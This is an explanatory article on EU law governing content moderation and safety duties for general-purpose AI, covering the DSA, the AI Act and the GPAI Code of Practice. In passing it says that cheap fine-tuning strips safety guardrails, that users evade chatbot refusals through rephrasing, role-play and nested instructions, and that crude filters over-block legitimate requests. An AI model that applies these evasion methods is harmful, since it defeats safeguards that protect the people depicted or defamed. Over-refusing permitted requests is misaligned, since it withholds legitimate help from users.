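# Content moderation duties and model-level safety obligations for general-purpose AI

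## Models, chatbots and platforms: whom the law regulates

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many different products. Such models generate text, images and video, and some of what they produce is illegal or harmful, such as fake sexual images of real people, scripts for fraud and propaganda presented as news. Once somebody puts that material online, it can spread widely before anyone checks it.

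A *content moderation duty* is a legal duty to find, remove, restrict or reduce the spread of illegal or harmful content, or to handle complaints about it. Social networks have had such duties for years. A *model-level safety obligation* is a legal duty on a model's developer to assess and reduce risks from the model itself, whatever product uses it. The European Union has a large statute for each. Chatbots fit neither category neatly, because a company that runs one does more than store what users upload and more than build a model. China, Britain and the United States divide these responsibilities differently.

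### Model, system, service

The distinction between an AI model and an AI system matters in law because different companies may make them. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) found 83 definitions of an AI system or something close to it, and 43 of an AI model, in regulations, standards and academic papers. The paper proposes its own definitions, which are easy to apply to today's chatbots. The model is the trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture, which specifies how to compute with them. The system is one or more models, an interface that takes in requests and delivers results, and the configuration that joins these parts.

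By that test, a chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions its operator gives it before every conversation, is part of the system, as is any database the chatbot consults while answering. Training data belongs with the model because it shaped the parameters. Filters that screen requests or finished images usually count as part of the system, though Sun and colleagues allow exceptions where a filter consists of trained parameters. Companies' own labels follow this distinction less consistently. OpenAI issued a "model card" for GPT-3 and switched to "system cards" with GPT-4, while Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3 Pro also covers safety filters in the product.

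The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) draws the line in about the same place. Under recital 97, which ai-act-law.eu reproduces, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The Act's definitions, in the European Commission's online text of Article 3, include a general-purpose AI model but no plain "AI model". They also assign roles:

- A *provider* develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, free or for money.
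- A *downstream provider* builds a system around a model, whether the model is its own or another company's.
- A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority. Private individuals who use one for non-professional purposes do not count.

An online service, such as a social network or a search engine, stores, spreads or finds material that other people have made. It need not use AI.

### One image, from prompt to search result

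Suppose a man gives a chatbot a photograph of a former colleague and has it produce a realistic sexual image of her. He posts the image on a social network under her name, and two days later it appears in search results for her name. Up to four companies are involved, and they differ in what they control, what they can know and what they can still do about the image.

The model's developer acts first and knows least about the victim. It chooses the training data, trains the model, and decides whether to keep the model on its own servers or release it for download. All of this happens before the man types anything, so the developer cannot know about this woman or this picture, but it can test whether the model will undress people in photographs when pushed. The developer can filter sexual images out of the training data, so that the model is bad at making them, or train the model to refuse.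 Neither measure is guaranteed to last once other people can modify the model. Sun and colleagues point out that a little cheap further training can get around a model's safety guardrails. A developer that has released a model for download cannot recall the copies.

The chatbot's operator is the only company that has the request, the photograph and the finished image before anyone else sees them. It writes the system prompt, sets the filters and controls the man's account, so it can refuse the request, block the finished image before he sees it, or shut him out. *Beyond Intermediaries* (Bassini and Palumbo, Verfassungsblog, 2026) uses deepfakes as an example of a risk that needs safeguards at both layers: constraints on the model can greatly reduce it, but the operator also has to restrict use by contract and filter the output. The operator cannot tell from a photograph whether the woman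 consented, although it can avoid the problem by refusing all sexual images of real people. Filters can also be too crude. *AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here* (Gahntz, 2023) describes how the image generator Midjourney for a time rejected prompts with words for the reproductive system, including "cervix". That would block a medical illustrator but do little to stop a user who knows a euphemism.

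When a model's developer and operator are different companies, the operator's choices can determine who is to blame, as in a Shanghai criminal case over the chatbot app AlienChat. The app's two developers had built it on another company's language model and argued that its ability to produce explicit text came from that model. According to Sun and colleagues, the court looked instead at how the two had changed the system prompts, configured the safety constraints and designed the interaction. In September 2025 it convicted them of producing obscene materials for profit, and they appealed.

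The social network had no part in making the image, so it could not have refused to make it. It can remove the post, stop recommending it, or suspend the man's account. Its own scanning may catch the image early, but usually the network learns of it when the woman or somebody else reports it. By then other users may have saved copies, and the network can do nothing about a copy on another site.

The search engine can only make the image harder to find, by dropping the page from the results for her name or pushing it far down the list. The image itself stays where it was. Each successive party in this sequence knows more about the particular harm but can do less to prevent it. The developer could prevent thousands of such images without ever learning of one, while the network can be certain about a single image only after people have seen it.

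If the man instead downloads a model and runs it on his own computer, no company operates the model or sees his request, and the only filters are the ones he leaves on. The site that offers the model for download can still restrict access to it. Gahntz recalls that in 2022 Hugging Face, which hosts models for developers, blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from the message board 4chan.

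### Two EU laws

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, regulates online intermediaries, which transmit, temporarily store or host information for others. Hosts include cloud computing and web hosting services, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Every host must run a *notice and action* procedure, through which anyone can report illegal content and the host must decide on the report and give reasons. Hosts that also spread their users' material to the public are *online platforms* and have further duties. The strictest duties apply to very large online platforms and search engines, which are services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU that the Commission has designated. *Embedded GenAI on Social Media* (Leerssen, 2024) explains that a host is not liable for a user's unlawful post until it actually knows of the illegality,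 and that hosts have no general duty to monitor everything they store. The DSA has applied in full since 17 February 2024, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Digital Services Act* page.

Much of the example fits this law easily. Illegal content covers whatever EU or national law makes illegal, and the DSA's preamble lists the unlawful sharing of private images without consent among its examples. The social network is an online platform. A post there counts as public if the group admits everyone automatically, but not if a human administrator picks the members. The search engine has its own definition, which covers services that return results "in any format", as quoted by the law firm Hannes Snellman. The chatbot is harder to classify. Its operator may be a host for the photograph that the man uploaded, but Leerssen thinks it quite clear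 that the output does not come from the user, so the host's privilege does not cover it.

The AI Act regulates AI systems mainly by use. It prohibits some practices, sets requirements for high-risk uses and leaves most others alone. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, added two prohibitions, on systems designed to generate or manipulate realistic intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material. These apply from 2 December 2026, according to a National Law Review article published before they took effect. General-purpose models have separate rules, which were not in the Commission's original proposal. Gasiola's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) explains that lawmakers added them as attention to these models grew. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, pass information to companies that build on it, and have a copyright policy. Providers of models "with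 systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk and keep the model secure. Under recital 97, these duties still apply when a company puts its own model into its own chatbot, in addition to any duties for the system. Since 27 July 2026, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has also been solely responsible for supervising systems whose model comes from the same provider, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026).

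Two thresholds of computing power largely determine how a model is classified. Both are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary calculations a computer performs during training. As a rule of thumb for the lower threshold, the European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that meets these criteria may still be excluded if it can do only a narrow range of tasks, and one that doesn't may be included if its range is wide enough.

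Under Article 51, in the European Commission's text, a model falls into the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold for the lower tier. The Commission can also place a model below 10^25 FLOP in this class, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It must amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the figure dated from 2023, that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update.

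The upper threshold is a poor guide to harm like that done to the woman in the photograph. An image generator trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP can make a convincing fake nude, so the provider of the model that made her picture may have only the basic duties.

### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

Both laws attach their heaviest duties to "systemic risk" but mean different things by it. CMPF, a media-freedom research centre at the European University Institute, observes that the DSA does not expressly define the term, so its meaning has to come from the duty to assess it. According to the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026), the largest platforms and search engines must assess risks that arise from the design, functioning and use of their services. One such risk is the spread of illegal content. PPC Land's *Systemic risk*, a trade-press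 explainer, distinguishes this from ordinary moderation, which deals with individual illegal posts. The systemic question is whether the recommender system, advertising and interface combine to spread such posts at scale.

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products that companies build on it.

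The same fake images can be a systemic risk under the DSA but arguably not under the AI Act. If a very large network's recommender pushes thousands of them into people's feeds, the DSA's duty plainly applies, whatever tool made them. Under the AI Act, someone has to show that the danger is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, which is difficult when weaker models can make the same images. The laws also treat size differently. Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, notes that a model provider with few customers can still create systemic risk in the AI Act's sense, whereas the DSA's regime depends on a large user base.

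Palumbo nonetheless thinks the gap may be small in practice, since "society as a whole" could cover almost anything and the two laws protect largely the same interests. Under recital 118 of the AI Act (ai-act-law.eu), a model built into a designated very large platform falls under the DSA's risk rules, and its provider is presumed to have met the matching AI Act duties unless significant risks appear that the DSA does not cover. Leerssen gives the example of Imagine, the image generator that Meta built into Instagram and Facebook. The presumption would not apply to a similar generator offered on its own website.

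### Three questions in dispute

The example leaves open three questions on which legislators, regulators and scholars disagree. The first is whether the rules for models should include duties to limit the spread of content, which would require a developer to act on an image after it has left the chatbot. The second is how such duties differ from safety obligations, since a single measure, such as training a model to refuse sexual images of real people, could serve either. The third is what the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 must contain, and in how much detail, for the AI Office and the AI Board, which have to assess it, to find it adequate. The code is voluntary, and providers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

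## The 2023 proposal to apply platform moderation rules to model developers

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the DSA had been in force for two weeks and the AI Act was still a draft. Neither contained a procedure for reporting a chatbot's answer. *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (Hacker, Engel and Mauer, 2023) proposed that lawmakers extend the core of the DSA's moderation rules for social networks to large generative models. These rules include notice and action, a procedure for reporting illegal content, and *trusted flaggers*, organisations whose reports platforms must handle first.

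They argued that regulation should generally target concrete high-risk uses rather than the model itself. A language model can write a birthday poem or rank job applicants, and a developer could never finish assessing every possible use in advance. Content moderation is an understandable exception because a notice concerns an output that somebody has already seen, so the developer does not have to predict it.

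*Understanding and Regulating ChatGPT, and Other Large Generative AI Models* (2023) appeared on Verfassungsblog on 20 January. A preprint of the full paper, *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models*, followed in February, and the conference version in June. The February abstract favoured rules for high-risk applications over rules for the pre-trained model. The final version keeps this as a general principle but adds three layers of obligations: minimum standards for all large generative models, stricter duties for high-risk uses, and cooperation between the companies along the value chain. The minimum standards are a concession because they regulate the models themselves. The moderation proposal did not change in substance between versions.

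### Notice and action on a social network

Take again the woman whose former colleague posted a fake sexual image of her. Under the DSA, the procedure runs as follows:

1. She fills in the network's electronic form. Article 16 asks for her reasons for thinking the post illegal, its exact location (normally a web address), her name and email address, and a statement that she is reporting in good faith.
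2. The network confirms receipt. If a diligent host could see from her notice that the post is illegal, without a detailed legal examination, the network now has "actual knowledge" of it. From then on it must act quickly or lose its exemption from liability.
3. The network decides, tells her the result and how she can contest it, and discloses whether it used automated tools.
4. If it removes or demotes the post, or suspends the man's account, it must give him a statement of reasons.
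5. Either of them can complain to the network for at least six months, and software alone may not decide the complaint. After that they can turn to a certified dispute body, whose decisions do not bind the network, or go to court.

The DSA also requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content and to stop processing notices from people who frequently send manifestly unfounded ones.

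Trusted flaggers use the same procedure, but their notices get priority. A national regulator awards the status to organisations that have expertise in spotting illegal content, are independent of the platforms and work accurately. They must publish annual reports, and the regulator can withdraw the status if their notices are too often imprecise. The DSA does not fund them. *There is literally zero funding* (2026) is a study of their role.

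The requirements for notice, decision and statement of reasons (steps 1 to 4) apply to every host. The rules on the complaint system, dispute bodies and trusted flaggers cover only online platforms, a difference that matters a good deal for chatbots.

### The same procedure on a chatbot

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about a builder she is thinking of hiring, and it replies that he has a conviction for fraud, though he has no convictions. She hires someone else, and he learns why weeks later.

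A builder who wants to report a chatbot's false answer to his customer has no web address to give, because the answer exists only in her chat history. If he asks the chatbot the same question, he may get an accurate answer or a different falsehood, because chatbots choose their words partly at random. A useful notice would have to describe what the chatbot did, giving the date, the version, the question and the answer. The builder can do this if his customer kept the text. It is much harder for the victim of a fake sexual image, because at first only the man who asked for the image sees it.

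"Removal" is just as awkward. Deleting the answer from the customer's history would erase the only copy without helping the builder with his next customer. As Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, observe, ChatGPT generates each output anew for a single user. Action on a notice therefore has to mean prevention, and that was the point of the 2023 proposal. But a duty to prevent covers a whole class of possible answers, and somebody has to decide how wide the class is. The company has roughly three kinds of fix:

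- A *filter* is quick, and the chatbot's operator can install one without touching the model. It might block any answer that contains both the builder's name and the word "fraud". It would miss "he went to prison for cheating customers", and it would suppress accurate answers about a namesake who really is a fraudster.
- A *refusal rule*, which the operator can write into the system prompt or the developer can train into the model, might stop the chatbot from discussing the criminal records of private individuals. This protects people who never complained. But users can talk their way around such rules: Lorente and Gardhouse list rephrasing, role-play and nested instructions, and add that attackers can automate the search for a wording that works.
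- *Retraining* changes the model's parameters, so it could help every product built on the model. It is also slow and costly, and there may be nothing to correct in the training data, since a model can put together a false claim that no document contains. Only someone with access to the parameters can do it.

A filter is probably the only proportionate response to a single complaint. Refusal rules and retraining make sense when many complaints show a pattern. The operator usually controls the filter, so if the duty bound only the model's developer, complaints would often go to the wrong company.

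Checking the fix is harder than on a social network, where the person who complained can reload the page. The builder might ask the chatbot about himself 20 times and see nothing false, yet the true error rate could still be as high as about one in seven. If false answers occur at random, *n* clean answers put the error rate below about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. He would need about 300 clean answers to get that bound down to 1%, and that covers only one wording of the question. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025), a paper on auditing chatbots around elections, compares moderation across languages and interfaces. A filter that works in the English app may do nothing in Polish, or for businesses that use the model through its API.

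Trusted flaggers look more useful here than individual notices. A specialist organisation can run hundreds of prompts, document the failures and repeat the test after the fix. But flaggers would have to produce illegal material on a chatbot, whereas on a social network they search for material that already exists. Producing child sexual abuse imagery would normally be a crime, so they would need a legal exemption. They would also need staff and computing time, which the DSA does not pay for. For the largest services, Article 40 of the DSA lets vetted researchers request internal data. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that researchers may use this data to judge whether a company's risk measures are adequate.

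### Whose content is the answer?

The extension needs new legislation only if the DSA does not already cover chatbot answers, which depends on who legally provides them. The DSA defines hosting as storing information "provided by, and at the request of, a recipient of the service". For a host, the liability exemption and the ban on general monitoring obligations both depend on that definition.

One reading treats the answer as the user's content. Vermeulen and Lemoine, of the consultancy AWO, suggested in an earlier post for the London School of Economics that users might count as having "provided" an output because their queries prompted it. On this reading, the chatbot company hosts everything its model generates, owes the builder nothing until he sends a notice, and no authority may order it to screen all answers for illegality. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search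 engine* describes this as a considerable benefit for a company whose product generates all its own text. The reading is plausible when a user dictates a libel and asks the chatbot to fix the spelling. It is weak in the builder's case, because his customer supplied only a name and the model added the fraud conviction.

Hacker and colleagues took the opposite view, as Leerssen did a year later. They wrote that users request information through their prompts but "can hardly be said to provide this information", because the model produces the text. They cited *L'Oréal v eBay*, a 2011 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a marketplace can lose the host's exemption if it gives up its neutral position, for example by promoting its users' listings. A service that writes the text itself is far more involved than a marketplace that promotes listings. If the answer is the provider's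 own, the exemption does not apply, and the builder can sue under ordinary national law without sending a notice first. The monitoring ban does not protect the company either, because it concerns information that intermediaries transmit or store for others. A legislature could therefore require the company to screen every answer. The DSA's notice procedure does not cover the answer either, a gap that the 2023 proposal was meant to close.

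A German court has since taken the same position in a case much like the builder's. On 28 May 2026 the Regional Court of Munich granted an interim injunction against Google over its AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that two Munich publishers had sued over false claims about them. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) reports that one summary wrongly described a publishing house as running subscription scams. Earlier German case law had shielded search engines from direct liability, but the court classified the summary as Google's own content and Google as a direct infringer. The judges rejected Google's argument that users can investigate further and verify the summaries.

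ASIS International (2026) reports that the publishers first sent Google a cease-and-desist letter earlier in the year, and that Google did not correct the text. The court noted that only Google could correct it. The ruling shows that direct liability can work without a notice system, at least for claimants who can afford a lawyer. Its value as a precedent is limited because it is an interim decision open to appeal, as Newswav's *German court finds Google liable for false AI answers in landmark case* notes, and because it came from a chamber that specialises in press and defamation law. It also does not settle what "provided by a recipient" means in the DSA.

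Other scholars think neither label fits. João Pedro Quintais, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam quoted by The Next Web, describes ChatGPT as a hybrid of search engine, platform and something close to a publisher of its own content. *Speech without a Speaker* (Bassini, 2025) discusses AI output as speech with no human author. Lorente and Gardhouse consider parts of the service separately. They concede that outputs fail the hosting test but argue that prompts pass it, because users supply them and implicitly ask the company to store them so that the conversation can continue. Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that paying users configure and can publish, pass more clearly.

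If this division is right, the exemption and the monitoring ban protect the company for the prompts it stores but not for the answers it generates. Chatbot filters often work by reading prompts, so a legal order to install one could violate the ban, depending on what the order requires. In 2019 the Court of Justice accepted that a national court may order Facebook to remove posts identical or equivalent to one already found unlawful, provided that Facebook does not have to assess the legality of each post itself. By analogy, an order to block one specific false claim about the builder seems compatible with the ban, while an order to block all defamatory answers does not.

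Marco Bassini and Andrea Palumbo, writing on Verfassungsblog, accept that generative AI fits the intermediary category badly, but argue on policy grounds for applying the DSA's duties to it and giving its providers the host's exemption in return. They trace this approach partly to Hacker and colleagues. They regard strict liability as unfair for content that comes out of a "black box", and think the arrangement would especially help companies too small for designation. However, someone like the builder would have no claim for what happened before he complained, and he may learn of the false answer only after losing several customers.

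### Objections to the extension

One objection is that a private conversation is not dissemination. Under recital 14 of the DSA, a service disseminates information to the public when it makes it easily accessible to a potentially unlimited number of people. Lorente and Gardhouse agree that ordinary chats don't meet this definition. In their view, links that users create to share a conversation don't meet it either, because no public directory or feed lists them, but published custom GPTs do.

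The objection counts against extending trusted flaggers and the complaint system, which the DSA reserves for platforms, but not against extending notice and action, which applies to hosts whether or not they publish anything. It is also less convincing as a matter of policy. If a thousand people ask about the builder and a hundred of them get the false conviction, it has reached a hundred people without anyone sharing it. EU law already separates generation from dissemination for other purposes. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) explains that the AI Act's transparency duties for AI-generated content apply when it is generated, and the DSA governs what platforms do with it afterwards. A notice procedure for chatbots would add a remedy at the point of generation, where none exists.

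Over-blocking is the more serious worry. Any host that risks liability has an incentive to remove too much, and the DSA counters this by giving the person who posted the material a statement of reasons and a right to complain. A chatbot filter has no such safeguard, and it affects everyone who might have asked, most of whom will never know that an answer is missing. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) predicts that copyright-style takedown would suffer "transplant rejection" in generative AI. It argues that one reason takedown works in copyright is that the law is fairly clear about what infringes. Whether a sentence about a builder is defamatory, however, can depend on facts that the company cannot check.

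Supporters can reply that the DSA's notice procedure already covers every kind of illegal content, including defamation, and that an unclear notice does not give a host knowledge of illegal content. American law professor Eugene Volokh has proposed a similar "notice-and-blocking" regime for false and defamatory statements by AI systems. Lawmakers could also require a chatbot to tell users when a filter has stopped an answer, and let users contest the decision. That would help somewhat, but few people will appeal over one missing answer. The safer course is to limit notices to specific false or illegal outputs and leave broad refusal rules out of the procedure.

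The third complaint is about duplicated rules. An expert in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA* warned of "clear overlaps between the DSA and the AI Act" on systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues could hardly have dealt with this, since lawmakers settled the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models only after their paper appeared. A company that runs a chatbot on its own large model may now have to assess some of the same dangers twice. Bassini and Palumbo answer that the two regimes differ in the interests they protect, in how risks arise and spread, and in which companies they cover. Their case for safeguards at both layers also applies here. When a user talks about suicide, for example, the interface can show a warning, end the conversation or contact the emergency services. The two laws do not overlap on notices, because the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose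 models does not entitle the builder to a decision on his complaint.

### From extending the DSA to reinterpreting it

Most later scholarship asks whether the DSA already applies; if it does, an extension would be unnecessary. Beatriz Botero Arcila of Sciences Po, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Is it a Platform?* (2023), argued that Europe can and should first address many of these risks with current content moderation law. She thought that some chatbots could already count as search engines. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) argued instead that generative AI is a tool for creating content and so probably falls outside the DSA. *Communication Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) called the question contentious, and Ershad (2026) was still examining in August 2026 whether intermediary liability can accommodate services that generate content as well as help people find it.

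The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine on 31 August 2026, but that designation alone does not achieve what the 2023 paper proposed. Vermeulen and Lemoine noted in their earlier post that the DSA's basic duties, such as naming a contact point for users, would apply to a chatbot classed as a search engine. Notice and action is in the next tier of duties, which applies to hosts. The builder could therefore use it only if search engines are hosts, as Lorente and Gardhouse argue, and if the procedure covered generated answers as well as stored ones. Otherwise his best option is Article 35, which requires very large services to reduce their systemic risks. Its list of possible measures includes faster handling of notices and cooperation with trusted flaggers, so the Commission could press the provider of a designated chatbot to adopt much of the 2023 proposal without new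 legislation.

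## How the EU's code for general-purpose AI ranks content risks

Unlike a notice procedure, the AI Act's duties for the most advanced models start before release, while the developer can still change the training data or postpone the launch. Whether a developer must use that time to look for risks such as fake sexual images depends on Article 55 and on how the drafters of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice interpret it.

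### What Article 55 requires

Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) reprints its text. These providers must:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, together with the sources of those risks;
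- track and document serious incidents, and report them to the AI Office without undue delay along with possible remedies;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The duty to assess and mitigate risks matters most for content, but it covers only systemic risks. If a provider concludes that fake nudes are a serious problem but not a systemic risk, this duty does not require it to do anything more about them.

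The Commission appointed independent experts to turn the article into guidance companies can follow. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments on safety and security. Adhering to them is not conclusive evidence of compliance. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the duties began on 2 August 2025 and the Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

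### From framework to model report

Suppose a company that has signed the code is training a model that is becoming good at biology. The process runs like this:

1. The company writes a *Safety and Security Framework*, which describes how it will assess risks, what level of risk it will accept, who is responsible, and when it expects its models to reach the next level of danger. It must have the framework ready at least two weeks before release.
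2. It identifies the systemic risks. It has to include weapons, because the drafters named four "specified" risks that every signatory must treat as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks (CBRN), cyber offence, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. It looks for other risks by a separate procedure, and writes scenarios for each risk it identifies.
3. It analyses each risk by testing the model, working out how harm could come about, and estimating how likely and how severe that harm would be. Independent outside evaluators also test the model, with exceptions, for instance if it is no riskier than one that has already been through the process.
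4. It decides whether each risk is acceptable. For the specified risks it must define *risk tiers* in terms of what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. A tier might be the ability to guide a biology graduate through making a dangerous pathogen. The company adds a safety margin, since tests can underrate a model and users can get around safeguards.
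5. If a risk is not acceptable, the company may not go ahead. It has to withhold or restrict the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The safeguards include filtering training data, screening inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, and giving access only to vetted users.
6. It sends the AI Office a *Model Report* by the release date, with its reasons for accepting the risks, its test results, at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and the topics on which the model should refuse. For its most capable models, it generally has to update the report every six months.

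After release, the company monitors the model and reports serious incidents. The deadline for a first report is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. It is 15 days for serious harm to a person's physical or mental health, or for a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

The developer sets its own tiers, and the chapter contains no numerical limit on risk. The AI Office can question the developer's reasoning, but the process is binding only for risks that enter it at step 2. Filtering sexual images out of training data is one of the code's safeguards, but the code requires a developer to do this only if it first identifies those images as a systemic risk.

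### How content risks moved through the drafts

Recital 110, in the AI Act's preamble, gives examples of systemic risk, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes and "the dissemination of illegal, false, or discriminatory content". Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties, so the code's drafters had to decide how much weight to give this one. They changed their minds more than once.

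The experts published their first draft on 14 November 2024, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) followed on 19 December, and its *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) followed in March. The final text is dated 10 July 2025.

| Version | Risks every signatory had to treat as systemic | Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images |
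|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation, including "large-scale disinformation or misinformation"; large-scale discrimination | Not listed; the drafters asked readers how to treat them |
| December 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; large-scale harmful manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight | On a second list, "additional risks for consideration", as examples of "illegal or otherwise harmful content" |
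| March 2025 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control; harmful manipulation | On a list of other risks "for potential consideration" |
| July 2025 | The same four | Among the examples that signatories must draw on when they look for further systemic risks |

The December draft was the first to split the list of risks. The November draft had one list and a sentence allowing signatories to identify further risks. The December draft had two lists, with commitments to treat the risks on one as systemic and to consider those on the other. Some accounts date the split to the March draft instead, probably because that draft drew the protests.

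The European Commission's March draft removed discrimination from the list of compulsory risks and weakened the promise to consider the remaining risks. It also made risk tiers mandatory only for the four compulsory risks, because companies and others had told the drafters that tiers might not suit the rest. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, based its sample company framework, the *Safety and Security Framework*, mainly on this draft, and the framework's summary of unacceptable risks names the same four.

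CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning*, a joint letter to the Commission from 5Rights, the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and others, complained that the March draft had downgraded child sexual abuse material and intimate images to voluntary measures. The draft did lower their status, but by less than the letter suggests, because they had never been on the compulsory list.

In the November draft, the manipulation category included election interference, loss of trust in the media, and the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge". The December draft dropped the words "disinformation" and "misinformation", and its examples were election interference and coordinated campaigns.

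Civil society had asked for some of this. CDT Europe, the Brussels arm of the Center for Democracy and Technology, wanted the drafters to add abuse material, intimate images and privacy to the November list. It also warned that people's views of what counts as disinformation often follow their politics, and that a vague category could lead developers to suppress legitimate speech. It said even a rule against sexual images could harm uses such as sex education if developers applied it crudely.

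### What the final text demands for other risks

If a model covered by Article 55 can produce fake sexual images like the one in the earlier example, and its provider has signed the code, Measure 2.1 requires the provider to first compile a list of risks that could stem from the model and be systemic. The list is based on five types of risk: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The examples that the provider "will draw upon" include "illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising, or false content", with abuse material and intimate images named expressly. The provider must also take into account incidents involving its own model or similar ones, and relevant information from the AI Office.

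The provider then analyses the characteristics of each listed risk. Samwald and colleagues call three characteristics essential, all taken from the Act's definition of systemic risk: specificity to high-impact capabilities, a significant impact on the EU market, and the ability to spread along the value chain. Six others, including how fast the harm occurs and how hard it is to reverse, are only contributing characteristics. Fake sexual images spread fast and are nearly impossible to recall, but they still do not qualify as a systemic risk if they lack an essential characteristic. A provider can plausibly argue that they are not specific to high-impact capabilities, because much weaker models can make them too.

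If the provider reaches that conclusion, it does not have to write a scenario for the risk, test for it, or decide whether it is acceptable. Outside evaluators do not have to examine it either, because the code requires them to test only for the systemic risks that the provider has identified. One duty remains under Measure 7.3, which requires the Model Report to describe the provider's process for identifying risks of these five types, so the AI Office can see the reasoning and dispute it.

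If the provider concludes that the risk *is* systemic, the whole process applies, including the rule against going ahead while the risk is unacceptable. However, where capability tiers are unsuitable, the provider may use other criteria for acceptance. That makes sense for content, because a tier needs a level that the model has not reached, and image generators have been able to make convincing fake nudes for some time. A better criterion might be how often testers who use every known trick can get the model to undress a person in a photograph.

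Under the final text, every signatory must consider these risks and then decide whether they count as systemic, so calling them "optional" understates the requirement.

Content harms can also fall under the code through incident reporting. The 15-day category covers serious harm to mental health and breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, whether or not the harm falls under one of the four specified risks. If the woman in the photograph suffered serious psychological harm, and the developer learned that its model had made the picture, the developer would seem to have a duty to report. A provider could object that signatories must interpret all their commitments in light of systemic risk. If that objection fails, the code has the slightly odd result that a developer may have 15 days to report a harm it never had to test for.

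### What "harmful manipulation" covers

Harmful manipulation is the only specified risk of the four that is close to content moderation. Samwald and colleagues define it as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. They single out multi-turn conversations and cases where people cannot reasonably detect the influence.

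A government using a model to hold thousands of tailored conversations with foreign voters, who think they are chatting with fellow citizens, is a clear case of what the code calls harmful manipulation. So is an attempt to deceive a finance minister with a model's help. A mass romance scam might qualify, since it deliberately deceives many people. A single forged video of a candidate on the eve of an election is harder to classify, because older tools may be able to produce it too.

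The category does not depend on whether the material is illegal or false. True statements could count if somebody used a model to target them at people's weaknesses on a large scale. Conversely, much illegal or false material falls outside it:

- The chatbot's invented fraud conviction for the builder is false and possibly defamatory, but nobody was trying to change a population's beliefs.
- A fake sexual image humiliates one person. If thousands of men make such images of thousands of women, the harm is large, but it is still not an attempt to manipulate a population.
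- Hateful posts and child sexual abuse material fall outside it unless somebody uses them as part of a campaign of this kind.

The chapter lists a model's tendency to "hallucinate" or produce misinformation as a possible source of systemic risk, separately from the specified risks. A provider should consider that tendency when it analyses a risk.

### The drafters' case

The drafters' first argument is based on the wording of Article 3(65), which requires a systemic risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The chairs and vice-chairs call this the core of the definition in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. They wrote the chapter assuming that its duties would apply to only about five to 15 providers. They also urged the Commission to state in its enforcement priorities that the duties apply only to risks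 specific to the frontier of capabilities.

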